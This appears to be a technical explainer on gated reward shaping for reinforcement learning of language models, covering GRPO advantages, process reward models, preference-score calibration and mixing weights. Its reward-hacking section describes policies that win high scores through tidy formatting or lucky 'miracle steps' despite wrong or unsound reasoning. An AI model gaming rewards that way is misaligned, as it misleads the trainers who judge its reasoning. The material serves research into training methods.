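# Gated reward shaping: combining a correctness check with a learned score of reasoning quality

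## Verifiable rewards, group-relative training and scores for reasoning

Gated reward shaping is a way of computing rewards when developers train a language model by reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that earned higher numbers. The method applies to problems whose final answers a program can check, mainly in mathematics and code. The usual reward for these problems is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Gated reward shaping adds a learned model's rating of the reasoning, with a gate that makes the rating's effect depend on whether the answer is correct. Researchers disagree about how to combine the two numbers, and their disagreement stems from the strengths and weaknesses of the usual reward.

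Training on that reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. In *G3PO*, Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026) attribute the shift to trained models exploiting flaws in the learned reward, and to the fact that fields like mathematics don't need a learned model to judge whether an answer is right. Lambert, who helped coin the newer method's name, writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were the first models to succeed with it. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant approach to training reasoning models after their initial training on text.

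### One problem, four rollouts

Lambert illustrates the method with a small problem, finding the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The policy, the language model in training, samples several complete responses to this prompt. Each response, called a rollout, contains reasoning and a final answer. The policy writes the answer inside a box command from mathematical typesetting, so a simple pattern search can extract it regardless of the reasoning. A program called the verifier then compares the extracted answer with the correct sum, 77, and returns the outcome reward *c*, which is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For coding problems, the verifier runs the generated code against test cases and commonly returns 1 only if all of them pass.

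Suppose the policy samples four rollouts.

- Rollout A lists the eight primes correctly and adds them up to 77.
- Rollout B counts 1 as a prime and arrives at 78.
- Rollout C forgets 2 and arrives at 75.
- Rollout D leaves out 2 and 7 but counts 9 as a prime. Since 2 + 7 = 9, the mistakes cancel, and the answer is 77.

The outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. To turn them into a change in the policy, the training algorithm needs to know which rollouts were better than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization, the older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the reward, and this network is typically about as large as the policy itself. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, dispensed with it. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes the average reward of the group as the expectation. The advantage of rollout *i* in a group with rewards *r*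 is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. In the example the mean is 0.5, each reward lies 0.5 away from it, and the standard deviation is therefore 0.5 as well. Rollouts A and D get an advantage of +1, B and C an advantage of −1. Some implementations divide by G − 1 instead of G when they compute the standard deviation of a group of G rollouts, which gives 0.58 here and advantages of about ±0.87. *OR Else* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on this convention, and adds a small constant to the denominator so that a group of identical rewards does not lead to a division by zero.

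The sign of the advantage sets the direction of the update. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in A and D more likely to appear again on this prompt, and every token in B and C less likely. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so training discourages rollout C's correct addition as much as the line where it drops the 2. To keep the change small, the algorithm stops pushing a token's probability once it has moved a set amount in the intended direction, and penalizes the policy for drifting away from a frozen reference copy. The policy then samples new rollouts and the cycle repeats.

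A rollout's advantage depends on the rewards of the other rollouts in its group. Pronesti and colleagues point out that a lone correct answer among G rollouts receives an advantage of (G − 1)/√G when the standard deviation is computed with G − 1 in the denominator. This is 1.5 in a group of four, about 2.5 in a group of eight, and 7.9 in a group of 64, the number Shao and colleagues sampled for each question. Researchers disagree about whether this is a defect. In their variant, Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues drop the division by the standard deviation because it inflates the weight of questions that the policy almost always gets right or wrong. Lambert replies that a hard question with one success among many failures may be the kind most worth learning from.

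### Groups that give no signal

If all four rollouts had been correct, or all four wrong, each reward would have equalled the mean and every advantage would have been zero. Learning from the outcome reward therefore requires a mixed group, one with both correct and incorrect answers.

How often does a group fail to be mixed? Let *p* be the chance that the policy answers a given prompt correctly, and let it sample G rollouts independently. All of them are correct with probability p^G, and all of them are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. Both cannot happen at once, so the probabilities add up:

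P(no signal) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses this formula to explain why GRPO stalls on hard problems. For groups of eight, the formula gives the following values.

| Success rate p | All eight correct | All eight wrong | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | about 0 | 66.3% | 66.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.95 | 66.3% | about 0 | 66.3% |

A group of rollouts almost always gives a learning signal on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, but two in three groups give none on a prompt it nearly always fails or nearly always solves. Larger groups help but take more computation. With 64 rollouts, the share of groups with no signal at *p* = 0.05 falls to just under 4%. Because *p* is the success rate on a single prompt, a policy can average 50% accuracy and still get no signal from most of its groups if half its training prompts are very easy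 and half are very hard.

On MATH, a collection of competition problems, Agrawal and colleagues found that a model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward on 45.6% of prompts. After one pass of GRPO through the data, the share was still 39.9%. On the harder DAPO-MATH set it fell from 82.9% to 78.2%, and a model nearly five times as large did only slightly better. Those figures cover only prompts that were too hard for the model. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PAPO*, also counted groups in which every answer was correct. As they trained a model with 7 billion parameters, the share of rollouts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%, because the policy was improving and more of its groups were uniformly correct. Accuracy levelled off over the same period. Tan and colleagues connect the two, which is plausible, though the timing alone would also fit a model that had reached its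 limit for other reasons.

DAPO, a popular refinement of GRPO, deals with silent groups by filtering out prompts whose rollouts all earned 0 or all earned 1. This stops them from diluting the update, but the model still learns nothing from them. Leaving them in can do some harm if training includes a penalty for drifting from the reference copy. Agrawal and colleagues observe that this penalty remains active when the advantages vanish, so it can pull the policy back toward the reference on the prompts where it has learned least.

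### What a correct answer leaves out

The other difficulty is rollout D, which contains three errors about which numbers are prime. It receives the same +1 as the sound derivation in rollout A, so training makes both rollouts more likely.

Such cases are common enough that Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) could sort them into six types in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. Four annotators examined correct answers from a small model trained on outcome rewards alone. The most frequent fault was the neglected precondition, as when a solution divides by *x* without checking that *x* is not zero but still reaches the right answer. Another type is numerical coincidence. A familiar example is cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4, which is correct. The paper's title refers to solutions that go through confused steps and then state the right answer without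 deriving it.

Mang and colleagues tested where those answers come from by making the model answer immediately, without reasoning, and collecting its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems that had produced miracle steps and 63% for problems that had produced other types of faulty solution. The researchers suspect that the model memorized some answers during its initial training on text. The experiment shows only that the answer was available without the reasoning, but this still supports the concern about rewards, because the outcome reward gives full credit to a solution that takes this shortcut.

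Leading models in 2025 made these mistakes too. On 32 questions, GPT-5 gave 29 correct answers, 4 of them reached by unsound reasoning, and o4-mini gave 25, 12 of them reached by unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues had picked questions on which every correct answer from their small model was a false positive, so these rates are a poor guide to how often the problem occurs in ordinary use.

The outcome reward also gives no credit to good reasoning when the result is wrong. In *ReCode*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning with test results and found that a careful plan for a program earns 0 if the code lacks an import statement. GRPO then reinforces the plan no more than it would gibberish.

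### Three sources of quality scores

A quality score, written *s*, is a learned model's rating of the reasoning in a rollout. In principle it can separate A from D, and it can rank rollouts within a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. Researchers obtain it in three main ways.

A process reward model rates the individual steps of a solution. It is trained on solutions whose steps are each labeled correct, incorrect or sometimes neutral, and it learns to predict each label from the problem and the steps so far. Lambert stresses that the label applies to the step itself, not to whether the solution is making useful progress. Human labels are expensive. A cheaper method is to continue the solution many times from a given step and record how often the continuations end in a correct answer.

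GRPO usually needs one number for each rollout, so the step scores have to be combined. Suppose the model gives rollout D a 0.1 for its list of primes and a 0.9 for its addition. The minimum is 0.1 and the product is 0.09, but the mean is 0.5, which obscures the low score for the primes. The product penalizes long solutions even when they are sound, because ten steps at 0.95 each multiply to about 0.6. The quality of the step scores also varies between datasets. Agrawal and colleagues found that products of step scores matched correctness reasonably well on a standard set of problems, but that many correct solutions on DAPO-MATH received low scores.

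The second source is a reward model trained on preference pairs, in which one of two pieces of reasoning is labeled as better. The model gives a whole piece of reasoning a single score. Fan and colleagues generated such pairs for programming problems. They had a large language model write a line of reasoning, then an improved version with redundant steps removed or transitions made clearer, then a degraded version with a factual error or a logical gap. Each problem gave three pairs: improved over original, original over degraded, and improved over degraded. On 219 pairs that people had checked by hand, their 7-billion-parameter model picked the better reasoning 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7% on the same pairs, so the low accuracy is at least partly due to the difficulty of the task.

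A rubric judge is a language model that grades a whole solution against written criteria. Tan and colleagues used a judge that reads the problem, a reference solution and the rollout, then returns 0 for fatally flawed reasoning, 0.5 for largely correct reasoning with minor issues, and 1 for fully correct reasoning. Mang and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each problem because, they argued, generic step scores miss the particular fallacies that lead to a right answer. Rubric judges need no step labels, but they have to grade every rollout in every group. Fan and colleagues rejected the approach because of its cost and delay, and because judges calibrate poorly when expressing fine differences as numbers.

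### Why preference scores have no fixed zero or range

Step probabilities and rubric grades lie between 0 and 1 by construction. Scores from preference pairs do not, and the reason is in the training objective. It comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Let s₁ be the score of the preferred reasoning and s₂ the score of the other. The model sets the probability that a judge prefers the first to

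P = e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

Dividing top and bottom by e^s₁ gives

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)) = σ(s₁ − s₂)

where σ is the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability:

Loss = −log σ(s₁ − s₂)

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. For example, scores of 2 and 0 give a preference probability of 0.88 and a loss of 0.127, and so do scores of 102 and 100. The data therefore do not determine where zero should be. The constant can even vary from problem to problem, because each pair compares two answers to the same problem. A score of 3 on one problem therefore need not mean better reasoning than a score of 1 on another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) concludes that a single score is not a probability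 of being correct, and that obtaining such a probability requires a calibration step.

The learned score has no fixed range because of the shape of the loss. The loss is 0.127 when the two scores in a training pair differ by 2, 0.007 when they differ by 5, and 0.00005 when they differ by 10. It keeps falling but never reaches zero, so wherever the training pairs agree with one another, a wider gap always lowers the loss slightly. Contradictory pairs and short training runs limit the gaps in practice, but the loss sets no maximum. An outcome reward can differ by at most 1 between two rollouts, so some methods bound the learned score before combining it with the outcome reward.

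### Reward hacking

All three kinds of score are imperfect proxies for good reasoning, and reinforcement learning trains the model to maximize whichever score it is given. This can lead to reward hacking, where the model raises its measured reward without doing better at the intended task.

Agrawal and colleagues give an example from a policy they trained only on step scores. A circle is inscribed in a square, a second square in that circle, and a second circle in that square. The task is to find the ratio of the smaller circle's area to the larger square's, which is π/8. The policy began by restating the problem at length under a numbered heading, then continued in tidy steps. The process reward model gave the response a high score, even though it contained a basic error and the final answer was wrong.

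A verifier is harder to exploit in this way, because tidy formatting cannot turn a wrong number into 77. But it can still be exploited. If the intended task is to reason soundly, rollout D is also a small case of reward hacking, and Mang and colleagues use the term for answers of this kind.

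## How a gated reward is built and what the mixing weight does

A formula combines the verifier's outcome reward, *c*, and the quality score, *q*, into a single reward. If *q* does not already lie between 0 and 1, a function such as the sigmoid maps it to that range. The mixing weight λ sets how much *q* counts relative to correctness. Many published rewards are variants of the four formulas below, which differ mainly in how they treat wrong answers and correct answers with low quality scores.

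### Four formulas

| Formula | Wrong answer | Worst correct answer | Best correct answer | Does every correct answer outrank every wrong one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum: c + λq | 0 to λ | 1 | 1 + λ | Only if λ < 1 |
| Gated bonus: c + λcq | 0 | 1 | 1 + λ | Yes |
| Pure product: cq | 0 | 0 | 1 | No, a correct answer with q = 0 ties with the wrong ones |
| Weighted product: c[(1 − λ) + λq] | 0 | 1 − λ | 1 | Only if λ < 1 |

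With a positive weight, all four formulas rank a better-rated correct answer above a worse-rated one. They differ in how they separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

The plain sum has no gate, so a wrong answer can still earn some reward for good reasoning. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) describes a version by Zou and colleagues that adds λ times the average step score to (1 − λ) times correctness. Correct answers always outrank wrong ones only if λ is below one half. At λ = 0.7, a wrong answer with *q* = 0.9 earns 0.63, while a correct answer with *q* = 0.3 earns 0.51. *Mental-R1* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) states a similar condition for a reward that adds a correctness term to a format term. A correct answer in the wrong format outranks a wrong answer in the right format only if correctness has the larger weight.

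A small weight keeps correct answers ranked above wrong ones, but the plain sum can still reinforce wrong answers because GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean. Suppose there are eight rollouts and λ = 0.5. One is correct with *q* = 0.5 and gets a reward of 1.25. Another is wrong with *q* = 0.9 and gets 0.45. The other six are wrong with *q* = 0 and get 0. The mean is about 0.21, so the wrong answer with *q* = 0.9 has an advantage of about +0.57 after dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training therefore makes that answer more likely, even though it ranks below the correct one.

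If a gate gives every wrong answer a reward of 0 and no reward is negative, a wrong answer's reward can never be above the mean, so its advantage is never positive. *What Broke & Why* (2026) replaces a sum with a gate in two lines of code. Its gate opens gradually as a graded measure of correctness rises.

The gated bonus and the weighted product are the same formula on different scales. Dividing the gated bonus by its maximum, 1 + λ, gives

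c(1 + λq) / (1 + λ) = c[1/(1 + λ) + (λ/(1 + λ))q]

which is a weighted product with the weight λ/(1 + λ). GRPO's division by the standard deviation removes any common scale, so the two formulas then produce the same advantages. A gated bonus with a weight of 1, for example, is equivalent to a weighted product with a weight of 0.5.

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) train on the rescaled bonus with that setting. They also analyze a simplified model in which a policy chooses among three actions and receives two yes-or-no rewards. For any positive weight, training in this model converges to the action that favors correctness, as long as that action sometimes succeeds. Their extra rewards are for properties like brevity and speed, but the algebra is the same for a score of reasoning quality.

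The pure product is the weighted product at λ = 1. It sets no minimum reward for correct answers, so if the judge wrongly gives a sound solution a 0, that solution gets the same reward as a failure. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) addresses the same weakness inside its quality score, which it multiplies by 1 − λₖrₖ for each of several kinds of fault, where rₖ is the share of steps with that fault. Every weight λₖ is below 1, so no single kind of fault can reduce the score to 0.

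### One group at several weights

The prime-number problem shows how λ affects the advantages. Rollouts A and D were correct, though D only by luck, and B and C were wrong. Suppose the quality score is 0.9 for A and 0.3 for D. The scores of B and C don't matter, because the gate sets their rewards to 0.

At λ = 0.5, the weighted product gives A a reward of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 and D a reward of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The group's mean is 0.40, and its standard deviation is 0.414 with G in the denominator. Rollout A therefore has an advantage of (0.95 − 0.40)/0.414 = 1.33. The same calculation at other weights gives the following values.

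| λ | Reward of A | Reward of D | Advantage of A | Advantage of D | Advantage of B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 1.06 | 0.94 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1.33 | 0.60 | −0.97 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.63 | 0 | −0.82 |

A weight of λ = 0.1 barely changes the training signal. The gap between A and D is 0.12, compared with 1.94 between D and the wrong answers. At λ = 1, the gap between A and D is 1.63, twice the gap between D and the wrong answers. The policy then learns nothing from D, and the push away from the wrong answers is somewhat weaker.

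All of this depends on A and D having different scores. If both had 0.3, their rewards would be equal, and the advantages would return to ±1 at every weight. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same result for a bonus that multiplies the reward of every correct rollout in a group by the same factor. The factor cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage. In a mixed group, a gated score can add information only by giving correct rollouts different scores.

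The effect of the mixing weight also depends on the number of rollouts. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two rollouts, division by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. One rollout gets +1 and the other −1, whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 1. If one is correct and the other wrong, the result is the same as with the outcome reward alone. The quality score has an effect only when both are correct, and then its weight makes no difference.

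In *H²R*, Tu, Li and Wen (2026) report one of the few published tests of the mixing weight, λ. They train on mathematical proofs with two rollouts per problem. A language model judges whether each proof is correct and grades its reasoning from 1 to 5. A correct proof earns 0.6 plus up to 0.4 for its grade, and an incorrect one earns 0, which is a weighted product with λ = 0.4. At their preferred scaling of the grade, accuracy was 42.0% with λ = 0.3, 45.7% with λ = 0.4 and 42.8% with λ = 0.5.

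Those figures come from 46 test problems with three answers each, so the gaps amount to four or five answers out of 138. If Tu and colleagues divided by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, the three weights would have produced identical advantages for the same rollouts. In that case, the differences are probably random variation between training runs.

### When a correct answer gets a negative advantage

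At λ = 1, rollout D has an advantage of exactly 0. With a slightly lower score it would have had a negative one, and training would have made a correct answer less likely. The condition for this is simple to derive. Let *k* of the G rollouts be correct, and let *m* be the mean reward of those *k*. The wrong rollouts add nothing to the total, so the mean reward of the whole group is *km*/G. A correct rollout with reward rᵢ is below that mean, and therefore gets a negative advantage, when

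rᵢ < (k/G) × m

Its reward has to be lower than the share of correct rollouts times their mean reward. For D, half the rollouts are correct and the mean reward of A and D is 0.6, so the threshold is 0.3.

The threshold rises as the policy improves. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct, six with *q* = 0.9 and one with *q* = 0.3. At λ = 0.5 their rewards are 0.95 and 0.65. The correct rollouts have a mean reward of 0.907, so the threshold is 7/8 × 0.907 = 0.79 and the weaker correct rollout gets an advantage of −0.46. D had the same reward of 0.65 but an advantage of +0.60, because only half the answers in its group were correct. At λ = 0.1 the weaker rollout's reward would be 0.93, above the threshold of 0.86, so its advantage would be positive.

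How small does λ have to be to prevent this altogether? The worst case is a correct rollout with *q* = 0 among *k* − 1 correct rollouts with *q* = 1. Its reward is 1 − λ, and the group's mean is (1 − λ + k − 1)/G. The first is lower than the second when

λ > (G − k) / (G − 1)

For a group of eight rollouts, the limit on the weight is 0.57 if four are correct, 0.14 if seven are, and 0 if all eight are. A weight of at most 1/(G − 1) therefore protects correct answers in every mixed group, but no positive weight does so when all the answers are correct.

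A negative advantage can be appropriate for a correct answer. Rollout D lists the wrong primes, and a developer may well want fewer solutions like it. However, an unusual but sound derivation would also get a negative advantage if the quality model scored it too low. The larger the weight, the more the outcome depends on how accurate the quality score is among correct answers.

### Groups with only correct answers

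In an all-correct group, *c* is 1 for every rollout and the weighted product becomes (1 − λ) + λqᵢ. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant part:

rᵢ − mean(r) = λ(qᵢ − mean(q))

The standard deviation contains the same factor:

std(r) = λ std(q)

Dividing the first expression by the second gives

Aᵢ = (qᵢ − mean(q)) / std(q)

and λ has disappeared. As long as it is positive, its size makes no difference. Four correct rollouts with scores of 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.79 get advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, whether λ is 1 or 0.01. The difference between a correct and a wrong answer in an evenly split group produces advantages of only ±1.

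Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive this cancellation for their own reward, which uses agreement with the most common answer in place of correctness. When they include the small constant ε, the denominator becomes std(q) + ε/λ, so the weight λ doesn't cancel completely. But at their values of λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.000001, the weight matters only if the spread of the scores is around 0.00001.

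They add that how far the model's parameters move depends not only on the normalized advantage but also on the policy's gradients, the clipping of large changes and the penalty for drifting from the reference copy. Still, a small weight keeps the quality score in the background only in mixed groups.

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the size of the effect with a group of eight correct rollouts, one of which has a lower secondary score than the rest. That rollout gets an advantage of −2.47, whether its score is lower by 0.01 or by 0.5. In a group of four wrong answers and four correct ones with full secondary scores, each wrong answer gets −1.87. These figures come from standardizing correctness and the secondary score separately before adding them. If GRPO standardizes the combined reward instead, the lower-scoring rollout in the all-correct group still gets −2.47, but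 each wrong answer in the evenly split group gets only −0.94. Under both methods, the correct answer with a slightly lower secondary score is penalized more than a wrong answer in the evenly split group.

In one of Leng and colleagues' runs, 16% of the math groups used for updates in the last 20 training steps were entirely correct. A gated quality score gives such groups a training signal they would otherwise lack, but that signal comes only from differences in quality.

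Whether that helps depends on how much of a small difference in *q* is noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) models each reward as a true value plus random error. When the true values are close together, most of the spread is error, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it to the scale of a real difference. In experiments on tasks without a verifier, using a reward model trained on preference pairs, removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the outputs. Removing it had little effect when rewards were sparse and noise-free.

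The cancellation also makes experiments harder to interpret. Random numbers in place of *q* would produce advantages of a similar size in all-correct groups, so a gain over the outcome reward could come partly from giving those groups nonzero advantages at all. Gwak and Ritter include a control with random scores for this reason. They also suggest a stricter control, in which the real scores are shuffled among the rollouts that share the majority answer. This keeps the size of the advantages and removes only the link between each score and its solution.

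Coarse scores behave differently because they often tie. Tan and colleagues tested the pure product with their three-grade rubric judge and report that all-correct groups with similar grades still had advantages near zero. Algebraically, this can happen only if the grades are identical or almost identical, which is likely with only three grades. The quality score adds nothing in those groups, so the product only partly solves the original problem.

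### Training without the division

Dr. GRPO, the variant that drops the division, uses the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r)

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) identifies the treatment of the standard deviation as the difference that changes what the two methods optimize. For a gated reward, this treatment also determines whether λ affects the advantages in all-correct groups. Without division by the standard deviation, the advantage in such a group is λ(qᵢ − mean(q)), so it scales with λ. At λ = 0.1, the four rollouts with scores from 0.79 to 0.81 get advantages of at most 0.001 in magnitude. Under the outcome reward, a group split evenly between correct and incorrect rollouts gets advantages of ±0.5, which are 500 times as large.

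In the prime-number group at λ = 0.5, the advantages without dividing by the standard deviation are 0.55 for A, 0.25 for D and −0.40 for B and C. The signs are the same as before because a standard deviation is always positive, so training still discourages the same correct answers. Dropping the division changes how strongly training discourages them and how much one group counts relative to another.

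The drawback is that a small weight can now make the quality score too weak for the model to learn from. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to call software tools. The reward for the correct call ranged from −3 to 3, and the reward for the required format was 0 or 1. With standard GRPO, 76% of the model's outputs had the right format. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, none did, although the model still learned to make better calls. The researchers attribute this to unstable training. The smaller range of the format reward may also have contributed, because without the division it isn't scaled up when the call reward is constant.

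### Groups with only wrong answers

A hard gate gives every rollout in an all-wrong group a reward of 0, so the group provides no learning signal, just as under the outcome reward. Neither λ nor the division changes this. A gated quality score therefore can't help with most groups from prompts that the policy nearly always fails.

When every rollout in a group is wrong, the plain sum still produces a signal. Each rollout earns λqᵢ, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ, as it does in an all-correct group. The best-rated wrong answer therefore gets a full-size positive advantage however small λ is. Li, Woo and colleagues conclude that no single weight is safe for a plain sum when the prompts include hard ones.

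One experiment used a deliberately bad second reward, which gave credit for negative final answers on math problems. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. A model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained at weights from 0.1 to 0.5, ended up giving negative answers almost all the time at every weight, though this took longer at smaller weights. Its accuracy on new problems fell to 2 or 3%, compared with 31% when trained with either the gated reward or correctness alone.

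However, a model with 4 billion parameters stayed close to its normal accuracy at a weight of 0.1, so the safe range of weights depends on the model. A quality score that usually agrees with correctness should also be less likely to cause this failure than a reward for minus signs.

Gating makes the weight easier to tune. Liu, Dong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on math with a second reward for keeping responses within 4,000 tokens. In a plain sum, lowering this reward's weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many responses were too long, and only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference. When they gave the length reward only for correct answers, making it a gated bonus, each reduction in the weight led to more responses over the limit, as intended. Their training also used DAPO's filtering, which may have removed some of the all-correct groups in which the weight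 would have cancelled out.

### StructReward, term by term

Published rewards often mix these formulas. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, train models to reason about images with the reward

R = 0.10F + 0.25C + 0.75CP(1 + 0.15K)

The letters stand for four measurements of a rollout.

- F is 1 if the response has the required structure, with numbered steps, a result for each step and a separate final answer.
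- C is 1 if the final answer is correct, so it is the outcome reward.
- P is the share of steps whose results match those of a reference solution.
- K is 1 if the last step's result agrees with the final answer.

P takes the place of the quality score, but it is computed by fixed rules that compare numbers, symbols and short texts, not by a learned model. Matches must follow the order of the reference solution, and each reference result counts only once, so repeating a step doesn't help. An extra step without a match lowers the share of matched steps.

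The first term, 0.10F, is added without a gate, so a wrong answer with the right structure gets 0.10. The second term gives 0.25 for a correct answer regardless of its steps. This is more than the format term can give, so every correct answer outranks every wrong one. The third term is a gated bonus. It is multiplied by C, so matching steps add nothing if the final answer is wrong. K, in the same term, raises the reward for matching steps by 15%. This increase is at most 0.1125, and is zero if no steps match.

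Some example rollouts, all with the right structure, show how the terms combine.

| Rollout | C | P | K | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, four of five steps match | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Correct answer, no steps match | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Correct answer, four of five steps match, last step disagrees with the answer | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Correct answer, four of five steps match | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.04 |
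| Correct answer, all steps match | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2125 |

The effective mixing weight is high, at 0.75 without consistency and 0.78 with it, compared with 0.4 in Tu and colleagues' reward. If every rollout in a group has the right structure, the format term is the same for all of them and cancels out of the advantages. The rest of the reward for a correct answer is 0.25 + 0.75P without consistency, which is the weighted product at λ = 0.75. With consistency it is 0.25 + 0.8625P, which corresponds to λ = 0.78.

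With such a weight, correct answers can easily get negative advantages. Suppose five of eight rollouts are correct. Four of them earn 1.04, but the fifth earns 0.35 because it uses a valid derivation that isn't in the reference solution. The three wrong rollouts earn 0.10 each. The mean is 0.60, and the fifth rollout gets a normalized advantage of −0.56. Li, Sun and Zhao acknowledge that a valid alternative derivation may not receive full credit for its steps, but in a group like this one, training also discourages it.

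The format term can also give all-wrong groups a training signal. If seven of eight wrong rollouts have the right structure, they each get a reward of 0.10 and the eighth gets 0. After subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the malformed rollout gets −2.65 and the others get +0.38. The division cancels the weight of 0.10, and training reinforces seven wrong answers for their formatting. Once the policy always produces the right structure, the term is constant and these groups again give no signal.

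Li, Sun and Zhao clip advantages at ±3 and discard groups whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.0001. The discard rule removes few groups except those with identical rewards, because one additional matched step in ten changes a correct rollout's reward by at least 0.075. A small difference in matched steps can still dominate the advantages in a group where every rollout is correct.

The full training procedure raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on four benchmarks from 60.3 to 64.4. It also included supervised training on example solutions and exercises in finding errors. The ablations removed some of those exercises but left the reward formula unchanged, so the gain is not evidence for the gate or these particular weights.

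## Why an unbounded quality score is passed through a sigmoid

Gated reward formulas assume a quality score *q* between 0 and 1, but a reward model trained on preference pairs returns a score *s* that can be any real number. Multiplying *s* by correctness causes problems when *s* is negative or when one score is far larger than the rest. The sigmoid deals with both problems, but how well it does so depends on its slope and centre.

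### Negative scores and outliers

If the reward were the product of correctness and the raw score, *cs*, a correct answer with s = −2 would earn −2, less than the 0 a wrong answer earns. In a group of one such correct answer and three wrong ones, GRPO would give the correct answer an advantage of −1.73 and each wrong answer +0.58, so training would discourage the only correct answer. The sigmoid turns −2 into 0.12, which is above 0, so the correct answer's advantage becomes positive and the wrong answers' advantages become negative.

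A negative score doesn't necessarily mean the reasoning is poor, because preference scores have no fixed zero. An equally valid reward model could add 10 to every score, turning a score of -2 into 8. Without a gate, this constant cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. But the gate keeps wrong answers at 0, so the constant shifts only the correct ones, and an arbitrary zero point can determine which answers training reinforces.

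Outliers cause trouble even when every score is positive. Here are four correct rollouts, one with a very high score.

| Score s | Advantage from s | Sigmoid of s | Advantage from the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.75 | 0.731 | −1.57 |
| 2 | −0.57 | 0.881 | −0.10 |
| 3 | −0.40 | 0.953 | 0.60 |
| 15 | 1.72 | 1.000 | 1.07 |

The score of 15 raises the mean to 5.25 and the standard deviation to 5.67, so the other three rollouts fall below the mean with almost the same advantages. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between 3 and 15 from 12 points to 0.047, less than a third of the gap it leaves between 1 and 2. The order stays the same, but the rollout with a score of 3 now has a positive advantage. Because all four scores lie above zero, where the curve is already flattening, the rollout with the lowest score is now the farthest from the mean.

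The outlier does more harm when the group also contains wrong answers. With four wrong answers and raw scores, the correct rollouts that scored 1 and 2 get advantages of −0.34 and −0.13, so training discourages two correct answers because of a single high score. After the sigmoid, all four correct rollouts have advantages between 0.63 and 1.23.

### Slope, centre and saturation

The general form of the bounded score is

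q = σ(a(s − b)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(s − b)))

The centre *b* is the raw score that maps to 0.5. The slope *a* sets how quickly *q* rises around that point. The derivative is

dq/ds = a q(1 − q)

The derivative of *q* with respect to the raw score *s* peaks at a/4 when s = b and falls toward zero on both sides. At q = 0.99 it is only about 4% of its peak. *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over only 4.4/a points of raw score, which is 4.4 points when a = 1 and 8.8 when a = 0.5, the value used for Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from Alibaba.

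A very small slope makes the curve almost straight over the range of the scores. In an all-correct group, dividing by the standard deviation then gives nearly the same advantages as the raw scores would, including the outlier's. A very large slope turns the curve into a step that maps every score above *b* to 1 and every score below it to 0.

If the sigmoid's centre is badly placed, the score saturates because all the rollouts land on a flat part of the curve. With a = 1 and b = 0, four correct rollouts with scores of 8, 9, 10 and 11 get values between 0.9997 and 0.99998. In a mixed group, their rewards are all practically 1, which is the same as using the outcome reward alone. Moving the centre to 9.5 spreads the values out to 0.18, 0.38, 0.62 and 0.82.

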